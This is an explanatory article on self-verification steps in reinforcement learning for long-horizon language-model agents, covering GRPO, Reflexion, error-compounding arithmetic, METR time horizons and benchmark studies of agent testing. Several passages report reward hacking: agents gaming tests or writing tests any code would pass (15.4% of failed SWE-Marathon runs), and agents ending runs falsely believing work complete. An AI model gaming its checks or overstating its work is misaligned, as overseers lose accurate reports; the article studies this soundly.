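# Self-evaluation and verification steps in reinforcement learning for long-horizon language model agents

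## What is a self-check, and how are long-running agents trained?

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next command. These agents repair software, search the web and operate other programs. Many of them also assess their own work along the way by running a test, estimating whether an approach will succeed, or rereading a draft before submitting it. Any such step is a self-check, and its result (pass or fail, a grade, a probability) is its verdict.

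Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Self-checks fit oddly into this scheme because they take time and add nothing to the finished work, yet their verdicts can redirect everything the agent does next. Those verdicts also resemble scores that training could use.

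### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to repair a calendar library that miscounts the days between two dates whenever the interval contains 29 February. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model the bug report and a list of available commands. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the function that counts days. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. After some searching and reading, the agent edits the function, tries it out, perhaps edits it again, and declares the job done. Tests that the agent never saw then check whether the repair works.

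A turn is one model output together with the environment's response. A run is the whole sequence of turns on one task, which papers also call a trajectory or a rollout. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which explains how the company's coding agent works, instead uses "turn" for everything the agent does in response to one user request, so a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

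A long-horizon task takes tens to hundreds of turns that depend on earlier ones. A hundred unrelated trivia questions would not qualify, because a mistake on one does not affect the rest. In a long-horizon task, an agent that blames the wrong function for a bug at turn 5 may spend the next fifty turns building on that mistake. The prompt also grows with every turn, so a long run can fill the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can read at once.

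### What the training rewards

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability given the text so far. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with the older form of reinforcement learning for language models, in which an episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score. An agent makes many decisions in sequence, the environment changes between them, and the agent sees only part of it. At step $t$ the environment has a full state $s_t$ and the agent receives an observation $o_t$. In the calendar example, the observation is the output of the last command, not the full behaviour of the library. A test run is then an action like any other, and it is useful because it reveals part of the hidden state.

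An agent receives an outcome reward once, for its final result, such as 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. It can also receive process rewards for single steps during the run, so it might get one for writing a script that reproduces the miscount. Zhang and colleagues combine both kinds in one function, which gives a task reward on completion, a step reward for progress, and zero otherwise. Training maximises the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted.

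*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes methods that use process rewards to train agents for web search. One, MT-GRPO, gives a small reward when a search command executes properly and another when the retrieved text contains the right answer. Another, StepSearch, rewards documents that add new evidence and deducts for overlap with earlier ones. Both rely on reference material that a trainer has but an agent in ordinary use does not. Li and colleagues also warn that dense process rewards can lead to reward hacking, where the model collects the reward without doing the intended work, or can teach agents to avoid their tools. They consider designs that put the outcome first more stable, but this is their interpretation of the field, not the result of a controlled comparison.

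An algorithm still has to turn rewards into changes to the model. For that it needs to know how a reward compares with what one could expect on the same task, and this difference is the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the established algorithm, typically trains a second model of about the same size to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same question and takes the group itself as the yardstick. If run $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

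$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

or in words, the run's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Under an outcome reward every token in the output (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives this same number. The update makes the tokens of a run with a positive advantage more probable and those of a run with a negative advantage less so. Two brakes limit the change. The algorithm stops rewarding a shift in a token's probability once the shift passes a set bound, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

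*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards. A separate model scores each reasoning step, and the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

If every run in a group earns the same reward, the formula's numerator is zero for each run and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also attributes the update to the spread of rewards within the group, regardless of how many runs were wrong. This matters for long tasks because when a task is so hard that every run fails, an outcome reward alone gives the model no signal for how to improve.

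Most recent work on research agents still uses GRPO, according to Li and colleagues. Studies that compare it with PPO generally find GRPO simpler and quicker to converge, and PPO steadier when rewards are noisy and come late. Implementations usually compute the update only on tokens the model wrote, including its self-checks, and skip the text that tools returned. When the whole run shares one advantage, training reinforces every check in a successful run along with the edit that fixed the bug, whether or not the check helped.

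### Kinds of self-check

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a measurable definition of self-verification for agents that work through a command line. They find the first moment in a run when the environment contains a complete solution, which they call the candidate. Self-verification is the task-relevant checking that follows, such as running tests, inspecting files or querying the state of the system. The verdict is "error" if the check exposes a defect, "no-error" if a completed check exposes none, and "unresolved" if the check yields no usable result, for instance because it timed out.

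In their example, the agent has written a script that waits for a database to start, using custom code to parse the database's address. Before finishing, the agent tries an address that includes a port number. The database program reports an error because the code has mistaken the host and port for the database's name. The agent replaces that code and tests again. The full sequence is candidate, check, repair and recheck, and it can fail at any step. To learn whether the agent's verdict on a candidate was right, Luo and colleagues replay the run up to that candidate in a fresh environment and apply the official tests. Depending on the verdict, an incorrect candidate is then classed as a detected error or a missed one, and a correct candidate as a correct pass or a false alarm.

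This definition leaves out everything the agent does before it has a complete solution, and long runs include a lot of such work. Defined more broadly, self-checks can happen at four points in a run. At each point, the agent may consult evidence from outside the model (a grounded self-check) or rely on its own judgement. The calendar repair includes an example of each.

| When | Grounded in outside evidence | Resting on the model's own judgement |
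|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The agent runs a script that reproduces the miscount and forecasts which of its outputs the edit will change | The agent puts the chance that the planned edit will work at 70% |
| After a step | It runs the script again and compares the day counts with a published calendar | It rereads the edit and finds no mistake |
| Before finishing | It runs the library's own test suite | It thinks back over the bug report and concludes that the patch covers it |
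| After the run | It reads the log together with the hidden test results and names the turn where the repair went wrong | It reads the log alone and grades the repair 8 out of 10 |

A false finish is a run that the agent ends believing the task is done, or nearly done, when the work does not pass the hidden tests. The check before finishing is the last chance to prevent one. A review after the run can only help the next attempt or training.

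Designers can also require a check early in a task. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for improvements to an agent's harness without changing the model. For repair tasks, the search produced an "edit gate", which requires the agent to state an invariant (a property that the code must preserve) and write a script that tests it before making the first change to a shipped file. For the calendar library, a suitable invariant would be that the days from A to B plus the days from B to C equal the days from A to C. The search also tried auditors that re-examined every finished answer, but did not keep them. Parashar and colleagues ran only one search per setting, so this is only suggestive evidence for favoring early checks.

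The division between the table's two columns is not sharp. When an agent writes its own test, a computer runs it, but the agent chooses what to test and what answer to expect. If the agent wrongly thinks 1900 was a leap year, its test will confirm the same error in its code. Outside sources also have gaps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, describes a check in which the agent drafts an answer, extracts the verifiable claims, retrieves evidence for each, and revises the draft with citations. This check cannot correct a claim if the collection lacks the relevant document. Some agents also cite irrelevant evidence because the format requires a citation. The procedure roughly doubles the time to an answer.

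Any self-check verdict can serve two purposes. It can guide the current run, as when the leap-year test fails and the agent goes back to the function. It can also serve as a training signal, which changes the model's weights and so affects every later run. Using the verdict for training adds a risk, because an agent rewarded for passing its own leap-year test could write a test that any code would pass and collect the reward without repairing anything. Trainers might instead score the verdict against the hidden tests, rewarding the agent for saying "fail" when the repair does fail.

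### From prompted reflection to trained checks

Early systems used self-checks only for guidance. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) combined an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a reflection model that reads the attempt and its score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The actor reads the notes before its next attempt. The agent's learning is stored only in these notes, since no weights change, and the system usually keeps one to three of them.

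Their best-known result comes from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato. With reflection, the agent completed a cumulative 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, in which it could retry the tasks it had failed. The simulation signals only that a task is complete, so in the runs behind this figure a hand-written rule determined when an attempt had gone wrong. The rule triggered reflection if the agent had repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. The agent then wrote its note, the environment reset, and a new trial began.

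The comparison agent worked under the same rule and the same resets but wrote no notes, and it stopped improving between trials 6 and 7. Reflexion's lead of 22 percentage points is therefore decent evidence that the notes helped. It says little about whether a model can recognise its own failures, because in these runs the rule did the recognising. (Shinn and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge.)

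Their programming experiments address that question more directly, because there the agent wrote its own tests, up to six per problem. On the 50 hardest problems of the HumanEval coding benchmark, translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% with both tests and reflection. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept reflection, it solved only 52%. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no reflection, it solved 60%, the same as unaided. The gain and the drop each amount to four programs, so their sizes are rough, but the experiment varies the check while keeping the model and problems the same.

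The quality of the tests also matters. On HumanEval in Python, 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another Python benchmark, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion scored slightly lower than plain GPT-4, at 77% against 80%. Reflexion did not improve the results of starchat-beta, a much weaker model.

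Notes of this kind are lost when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers next used training to build self-correction into the model's weights. KnowSelf, for example, trains agents in text-based games on pairs of better and worse outputs, and SWEET-RL trains a separate critic to suggest revisions to the agent. More recent work trains the checking step itself. Luo and colleagues let a small model work until it has a complete candidate solution, then hand the run to a stronger model, which checks the candidate, repairs any defect it finds and checks again. The small model then learns to imitate only the stronger model's part. The handover matters because a strong model checking its own solutions will rarely show how to catch the errors that a weaker one makes.

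This is distillation, a form of imitation, not reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues keep a demonstration if the final state passes the official tests, and do not score the self-check. A careless self-check therefore stays in the training data if the run passes those tests.

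## What can checking do for a long task, in principle?

Training an agent to check its work makes sense only if the checks improve its runs. That depends on how errors build up over a long task, how many the checks remove, and how many new ones they cause.

### Compounding errors and the break-even point

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the calendar repair takes 200 steps and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result. If errors are independent across steps, the agent succeeds with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Now add a check after every step that catches 80% of errors, and suppose the agent repairs every error caught. Only 0.2% of steps then leave an error behind, and the probability of success rises to $0.998^{200}$, or about 67%. On a ten-step task, the same check would raise the probability of success only from about 90% to 98%.

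A realistic check also flags some correct steps. If it flags 5% of them, and a fifth of the resulting "repairs" introduce an error, checking breaks about 1% of all steps, which is roughly the agent's original error rate. Success then falls to about 9%, which is worse than without checking.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of an agent for business software, gives the general condition. Let $p$ be the chance that a step is right, $c$ the share of errors the check catches, $r$ the share of caught errors that the agent repairs, $f$ the share of correct steps that set off a false alarm, and $b$ the share of false alarms that end in damage. With the check, the chance that a step ends up right is

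$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1-p)\,cr$$

The first term counts correct steps that survive the check, and the second counts errors that the agent catches and fixes. Subtracting $p$ shows that the check helps only if

$$(1-p)\,cr > p\,fb$$

In the example, the left side is 0.0080 and the right side is 0.0099, so the check does harm. The study's claim that checks are more valuable on long tasks is a hypothesis, because its own data do not test it cleanly.

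The condition also depends on the agent's error rate. The check in the example neither helps nor hurts an agent that errs on about 1.2% of steps. For an agent that errs on 2%, the same check would raise success over 200 steps from 1.8% to 6.2%. As an agent improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to damage, so a check that once helped can become harmful unless its false alarms also become rarer.

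Repairing errors matters as much as detecting them, because the formula multiplies $c$ by $r$. Luo and colleagues found that command-line agents repair only about half of the errors their checks correctly expose. If $r$ is one half and there are no false alarms, the 67% in the example drops to 30%.

The same trade-off determines when to stop repairing. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) considers an agent deciding whether to run another round of repair on a complete plan. If $q$ is the probability that the plan is correct, $\alpha$ the chance that repair fixes an incorrect plan and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a correct one, another round changes the probability of success by $(1-q)\alpha - q\beta$. Once $q$ exceeds $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, another round makes success less likely. With a 50% chance of fixing an incorrect plan and a 10% chance of breaking a correct one, the agent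 should stop when it is more than 83% sure the plan is correct.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), language models that revised answers based on their own verdicts changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This happened even when a revision required nine sampled verdicts to agree that the answer was wrong. The experiment tested answers to single problems, not agent runs.

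### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The 200-step example assumes that the risk of a fatal error stays the same throughout the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents behave roughly this way, with a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this chance is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

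Ord drew on data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR runs agents on tasks that it has also timed, or estimated, for human experts. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined likewise. Under a constant hazard, the ratio between the two is the same for every agent:

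$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. Human success fell more slowly on long tasks, possibly because people are better at correcting failed subtasks, though the human curve also combined results from people of different ability.

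The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is even lower for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, according to Blockchain News's report of METR's measurements. METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The ratio is therefore at most 0.19. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be above five hours.

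The two horizons lie further apart than Ord's model predicts, which suggests that risk falls as a task goes on. The poor fit therefore doesn't show that early errors make later ones more likely. If that were the whole explanation, risk would rise during the task, failures would cluster late, and the horizons would lie closer together than predicted. Ord accepted the falling-risk interpretation in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the METR data and found a declining hazard for every model.

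But a declining curve can also arise when every task has a constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its success rate over the whole set falls to 80% at about 42 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours 38 minutes, again a ratio of 0.19. The agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, so the runs that survive are increasingly on easy tasks, and the average hazard falls although no single task becomes safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Tasks that take humans equally long can differ this much in difficulty for an agent. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work.

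*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the problem is general. Falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks can all produce a ratio below 1/4 on METR's type of curve, given suitable differences between tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases, because when tasks differ greatly, runs of any one task tend to agree. Using that agreement, Zhao found signs of a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data release. In the newer release, the signs disappear for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The method also rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and a rising hazard could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time.

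*Beyond pass@1* (2026) infers from a steep fall in reliability on longer tasks that errors at different steps are positively correlated. This inference is doubtful because, if the error rate per step stays fixed, positive correlation concentrates errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without errors. An error rate that rises over the course of a run would explain the steep fall better.

### When errors cause further errors

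An experiment can test whether one error leads to another by changing the earlier part of a run while keeping the next step the same. Success curves cannot show this. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

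Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but by turn 15 even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake isn't counted again.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline must come from the length of the text. Smaller models declined, while models with over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the largest models. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in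 the most likely way will continue a history of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models behaved differently in thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible explanation is that they did not see their thinking from earlier turns and tended to work out each turn without referring to previous answers. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it tested the effect of thinking on only this model family.

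Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total at every turn and recalculate the full history if necessary, but this did not reliably help. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in early turns, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating. Removing older turns from the context worked better, though this is possible only when the next step does not depend on them.

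Keeping a running total is much simpler than repairing software, where an agent can reach a correct result in several ways. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that such labels are subjective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which grades the published evidence, rates the claim that errors make later errors more likely as moderately supported.

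If any error is fatal, as in the 200-step example, further errors make no difference to the outcome. Self-conditioning matters when an agent can survive a single error or undo it. An early check then also prevents some later errors, a benefit the break-even formula omits. To get that benefit, the agent may need to remove the mistake from its context as well as from its work.

### A million steps without an error

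Error correction can in principle let an agent complete tasks of almost any length. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

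MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. It never sees the rest of the run, so a history of errors cannot build up in its context. Several calls answer the same question, and the system accepts an answer once it has $k$ more votes than any other. If each call is right with probability $p$ and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote selects the right answer with probability

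$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning mode. They report error rates of around 1 in 1,000 for its shorter responses. At that rate, a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. With voting, the formula gives one wrong decision in a billion, or a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

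This depends on the errors being largely independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time it sees a position, more votes will only confirm the wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any output that was longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, since both were signs of confusion. When they kept such outputs, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Even with the filter, one step took 18 rounds to decide.

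Sinha and colleagues, in contrast, gained little from majority voting on their running totals. One likely reason is that all their samples came from the same conversation, which included earlier errors, whereas each MAKER call starts afresh.

MAKER shows the value of error correction, but its models never judge whether a move is right. A program counts matching answers and rejects outputs by length and format. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting as "stochastic redundancy", meaning that reliability comes from repeated random samples. The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. Every step has one expected answer, and the strategy is known in advance, which Cognizant, the developer, acknowledges in its own summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). Five agents repairing the calendar library might write five different patches that all work. A program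 that counts identical answers would find no winner, so a test would be needed to tell which patches work.

### What a useful self-check needs

A self-check can help only if the agent can detect the error from the evidence it has. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that if two situations look identical to an agent, any report it makes will be the same in both and so cannot reveal the difference. If the agent tests the calendar library only on dates after 1950, a version that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year looks the same as a correct one. The agent can find the error with one comparison against a published calendar for 1900, but not by reflecting further on those test results.

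The check must also not share the blind spot that caused the error. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes this point about systems in which one model checks another, and recommends a checker that fails in different ways from the model doing the work. This puts an agent that checks itself at a disadvantage. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each accepted its own wrong answers more often than those of other models, after adjustment for how easily each model's errors passed in general. Shared blind spots could explain this, but the models may also have favored answers written in a familiar style.

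Models sometimes miss errors that they have the knowledge to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output but correct the same error in text from someone else. Its measure of this gap averaged 64.5% across models. Inserting a single word that signals a correction, like "However", reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. Training could plausibly remove this kind of blind spot, but an agent that believes 1900 was a leap year needs outside evidence to find the mistake.

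Once the agent has found an error, it must be able to repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as distinct abilities. In a long task, the error may have occurred fifty turns earlier, and repairing it may mean abandoning the whole approach. Some actions can't be undone, so the agent needs to check them beforehand. For example, it needs to check an email's recipient list before sending the email.

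Finally, the computation needed for checking must fit the budget. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents received a one-bit message after every failed submission and then tried a repair. Completion rose by 8 to 16 percentage points, but the agents also broke working features more often, by 3 to 9 points, and made between 47 and 294 extra calls per chain of tasks. The message came from outside the agent, so a self-check would need additional computation to produce its own verdict. If every check in the 200-step example takes one turn, checking each step doubles the length of the run. A developer could instead use those turns for a second, independent attempt, which would raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds from 13% to 25%, though choosing between the two would again require a check.

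## Do current agents finish more tasks when they check their work?

The break-even condition specifies when a check is worth running, and studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether current agents meet it. On very long tasks, some agents stop with faulty work that a better check could have caught, while others run out of time. On shorter repair tasks, telling agents to write more or fewer tests made little measurable difference. Results depend more on what a check compares and when it happens in the run than on the number of tests.

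### Stopping too early and running out of time

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks. In one, the agent repairs software that measures flooding from satellite images. In another, it acts as outside counsel on four legal matters with about 600 documents. Runs averaged 239 turns and 89 minutes, and the usual limit was 90 minutes. At the end of each run, a program scored several subtasks from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. In many tasks, the visible tests covered little more than file formats and a few easy examples, and most of the score came from harder, hidden cases, so agents had to devise their own checks to tell whether they had finished.

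Li and colleagues count a task as solved at a score of 0.95 or more. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that score, and the best model, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks. Of the unresolved runs, 518 (79%) ran out of time while the agent was still working, 124 (19%) ended when the agent stopped on its own, and the remaining 3% ended in harness errors. These percentages are based on 660 runs, but 782 runs minus 50 passes leaves 732, and Li and colleagues don't explain the missing 72. Depending on how the missing runs ended, timeouts still account for between 71% and 81% of all 732.

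Of the 124 runs that agents ended themselves, 14 scored at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these false finishes and conclude that agents systematically overestimate how complete their work is. Fourteen runs are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially because half come from the legal task, where seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left.

The score is also only a proxy for what the agent believed. If an agent stopped at 0.40, convinced it had finished, this definition would not count that as a false finish. An agent that stopped at 0.10 may have given up. Early exits averaged 0.11 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.51 for its successor, Kimi K2.7 Code. Li and colleagues do not report asking agents how likely their work was to pass, which would have measured overconfidence directly.

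The timeouts matter for self-checks because every check takes time. Of the 90 runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95, only 14 were false finishes. Many of the others probably ran out of time, and an extra round of testing could have hurt those runs. Li and colleagues suggest that avoiding repeated verification loops may help more than a comparable improvement in single-step reasoning, but they did not measure how much time agents spent on checks. Most timed-out runs were also far from complete, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model, so saving a few minutes would not have been enough to finish a typical one. The number of timeouts also partly reflects the benchmark's design, because Li and colleagues adjusted task difficulty by running one model on the tasks for 90 minutes at a time.

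### What goes wrong in longer projects

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set larger tasks, such as writing a C compiler or building a working copy of Slack. Agents had 2 to 10 hours for work estimated to take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted each of the 20 tasks five times, and none solved more than 30%.

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read 746 failed runs from ten of the tasks and name the main cause of each failure. They excluded 141 runs that crashed before the agent did anything and 79 that left too little evidence. GPT-5.5 named the following main causes for the other 526.

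| Main cause | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | The agent submitted code that does not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Timeout | Time ran out before a clean submission | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | The agent tried to game the tests | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent stopped before the work was complete | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor self-verification | The agent checked its work, but inadequately | 21 | 4.0% |

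Poor checking comes last in this table, yet GPT-5.5 flagged some weakness in the agent's checking in 524 of the 526 runs. The second figure is weak evidence for better self-checks, because any fault exposed by the hidden tests would also have been exposed by a sufficiently similar test run by the agent. GPT-5.5 labelled only failed runs, so it is unknown how many successful ones would have received the same flag. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a flag attached to nearly every run has limited diagnostic value, and that they did not compare GPT-5.5's labels with those of another model.

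The case studies show how much the categories overlap. In one run that counts as poor self-verification, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers can run. The agent's own test program reported 34,212 passes and no failures, and it submitted the work with full confidence. The hidden tests were stricter and included cases that the agent's program had silently accepted.

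In another run, the same model built a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. The agent submitted it near the end of its time even though testing had found the two failures, so the run counts as premature termination. A third agent wrote a program for a graphics processor that worked on the default test input but crashed on other configurations. That counts as an implementation failure, though testing more configurations would have revealed it. Better checking could therefore have prevented more than 4% of the failures, but we can't tell from the labels how many more.

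The 31% of failures due to timeouts is also not comparable to the 79% in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. Li and colleagues classified runs by how they ended. Desai and colleagues gave cheating, poor checking and broken code priority over timeouts, so a run that reached the time limit with broken code could count as an implementation failure. Desai and colleagues also used longer time limits.

Agents in SWE-Marathon did not know their time limit, so it was hard for them to judge whether they had time for another check. In Terminus 2, an open-source harness that Desai and colleagues used to compare models, 32% of tool calls duplicated an earlier call in the same run. Not all of these calls were wasted, because rerunning a test after an edit would count as a duplicate. A stricter count, which includes only cases such as rereading the same file or making an edit that changes nothing, is still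 6% to 18% of tool calls, depending on the harness.

### Does writing more tests help?

Prompting agents to test their work does not guarantee that they will solve more tasks, even if weak checking causes failures. *Building to the Test* does suggest that agents need prompting, since none of its agents started adequate validation on their own in 18 runs.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. In 3,000 of these runs, six models worked in the same minimal harness. Its prompt recommended testing edge cases but let the model decide whether, when and how to test. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the paper's counts.

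| Model | Runs with a new test file | Solved overall | Solved, with test file | Solved, without test file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | 75% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 63% | 67% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 61% | 43% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 63% | 40% |

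GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking almost always wrote one and solved 63.4%. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the models also differ in ability.

Within a single model, the pattern is mostly reversed. Five of the six models did better in runs with a new test file than in runs without one, although for GPT-5.2, Kimi and MiniMax one of those two groups has at most 12 runs. DeepSeek's gap is 23 percentage points, but this doesn't prove that tests help either, since its agent may have skipped them in runs that had already gone wrong. Agents also ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.5 times on average) than on tasks they solved (4.8 times), perhaps because hard tasks prompt more testing. Differences in model ability and task difficulty could explain all of these patterns.

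Chen and colleagues therefore reran four of the models with changed prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any.

| Model | Instruction | Runs that changed as intended | Tasks solved, of 500 | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
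| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 newly solved 27 tasks but no longer solved 27 others, and it used more tokens. Without test files, Kimi solved slightly fewer tasks and used about half as many input tokens.

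Writing tests may still help slightly. When told not to write them, Kimi and DeepSeek together failed 113 tasks they had previously solved and solved 91 they had previously failed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. Chen and colleagues warn that the intervals include losses large enough to matter.

The experiment also did not compare checking with no checking. It counted only new Python files named as tests, and agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a function from the command line. Many of the new files were not tests in the strict sense. Across the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, the files contained 44,196 statements that print a value, which the agent must then read and judge, and only 8,796 that check a condition automatically.

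The tasks were also fairly short, which left less for a check to prevent. Agents made about 20 model calls per task with GPT-5.2 and about 40 with Gemini, compared with an average of 239 turns per run in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

SWE-bench Verified has flaws that could hide a benefit from checking. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, so some well-checked repairs count as failures. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which can let them solve those problems without testing.

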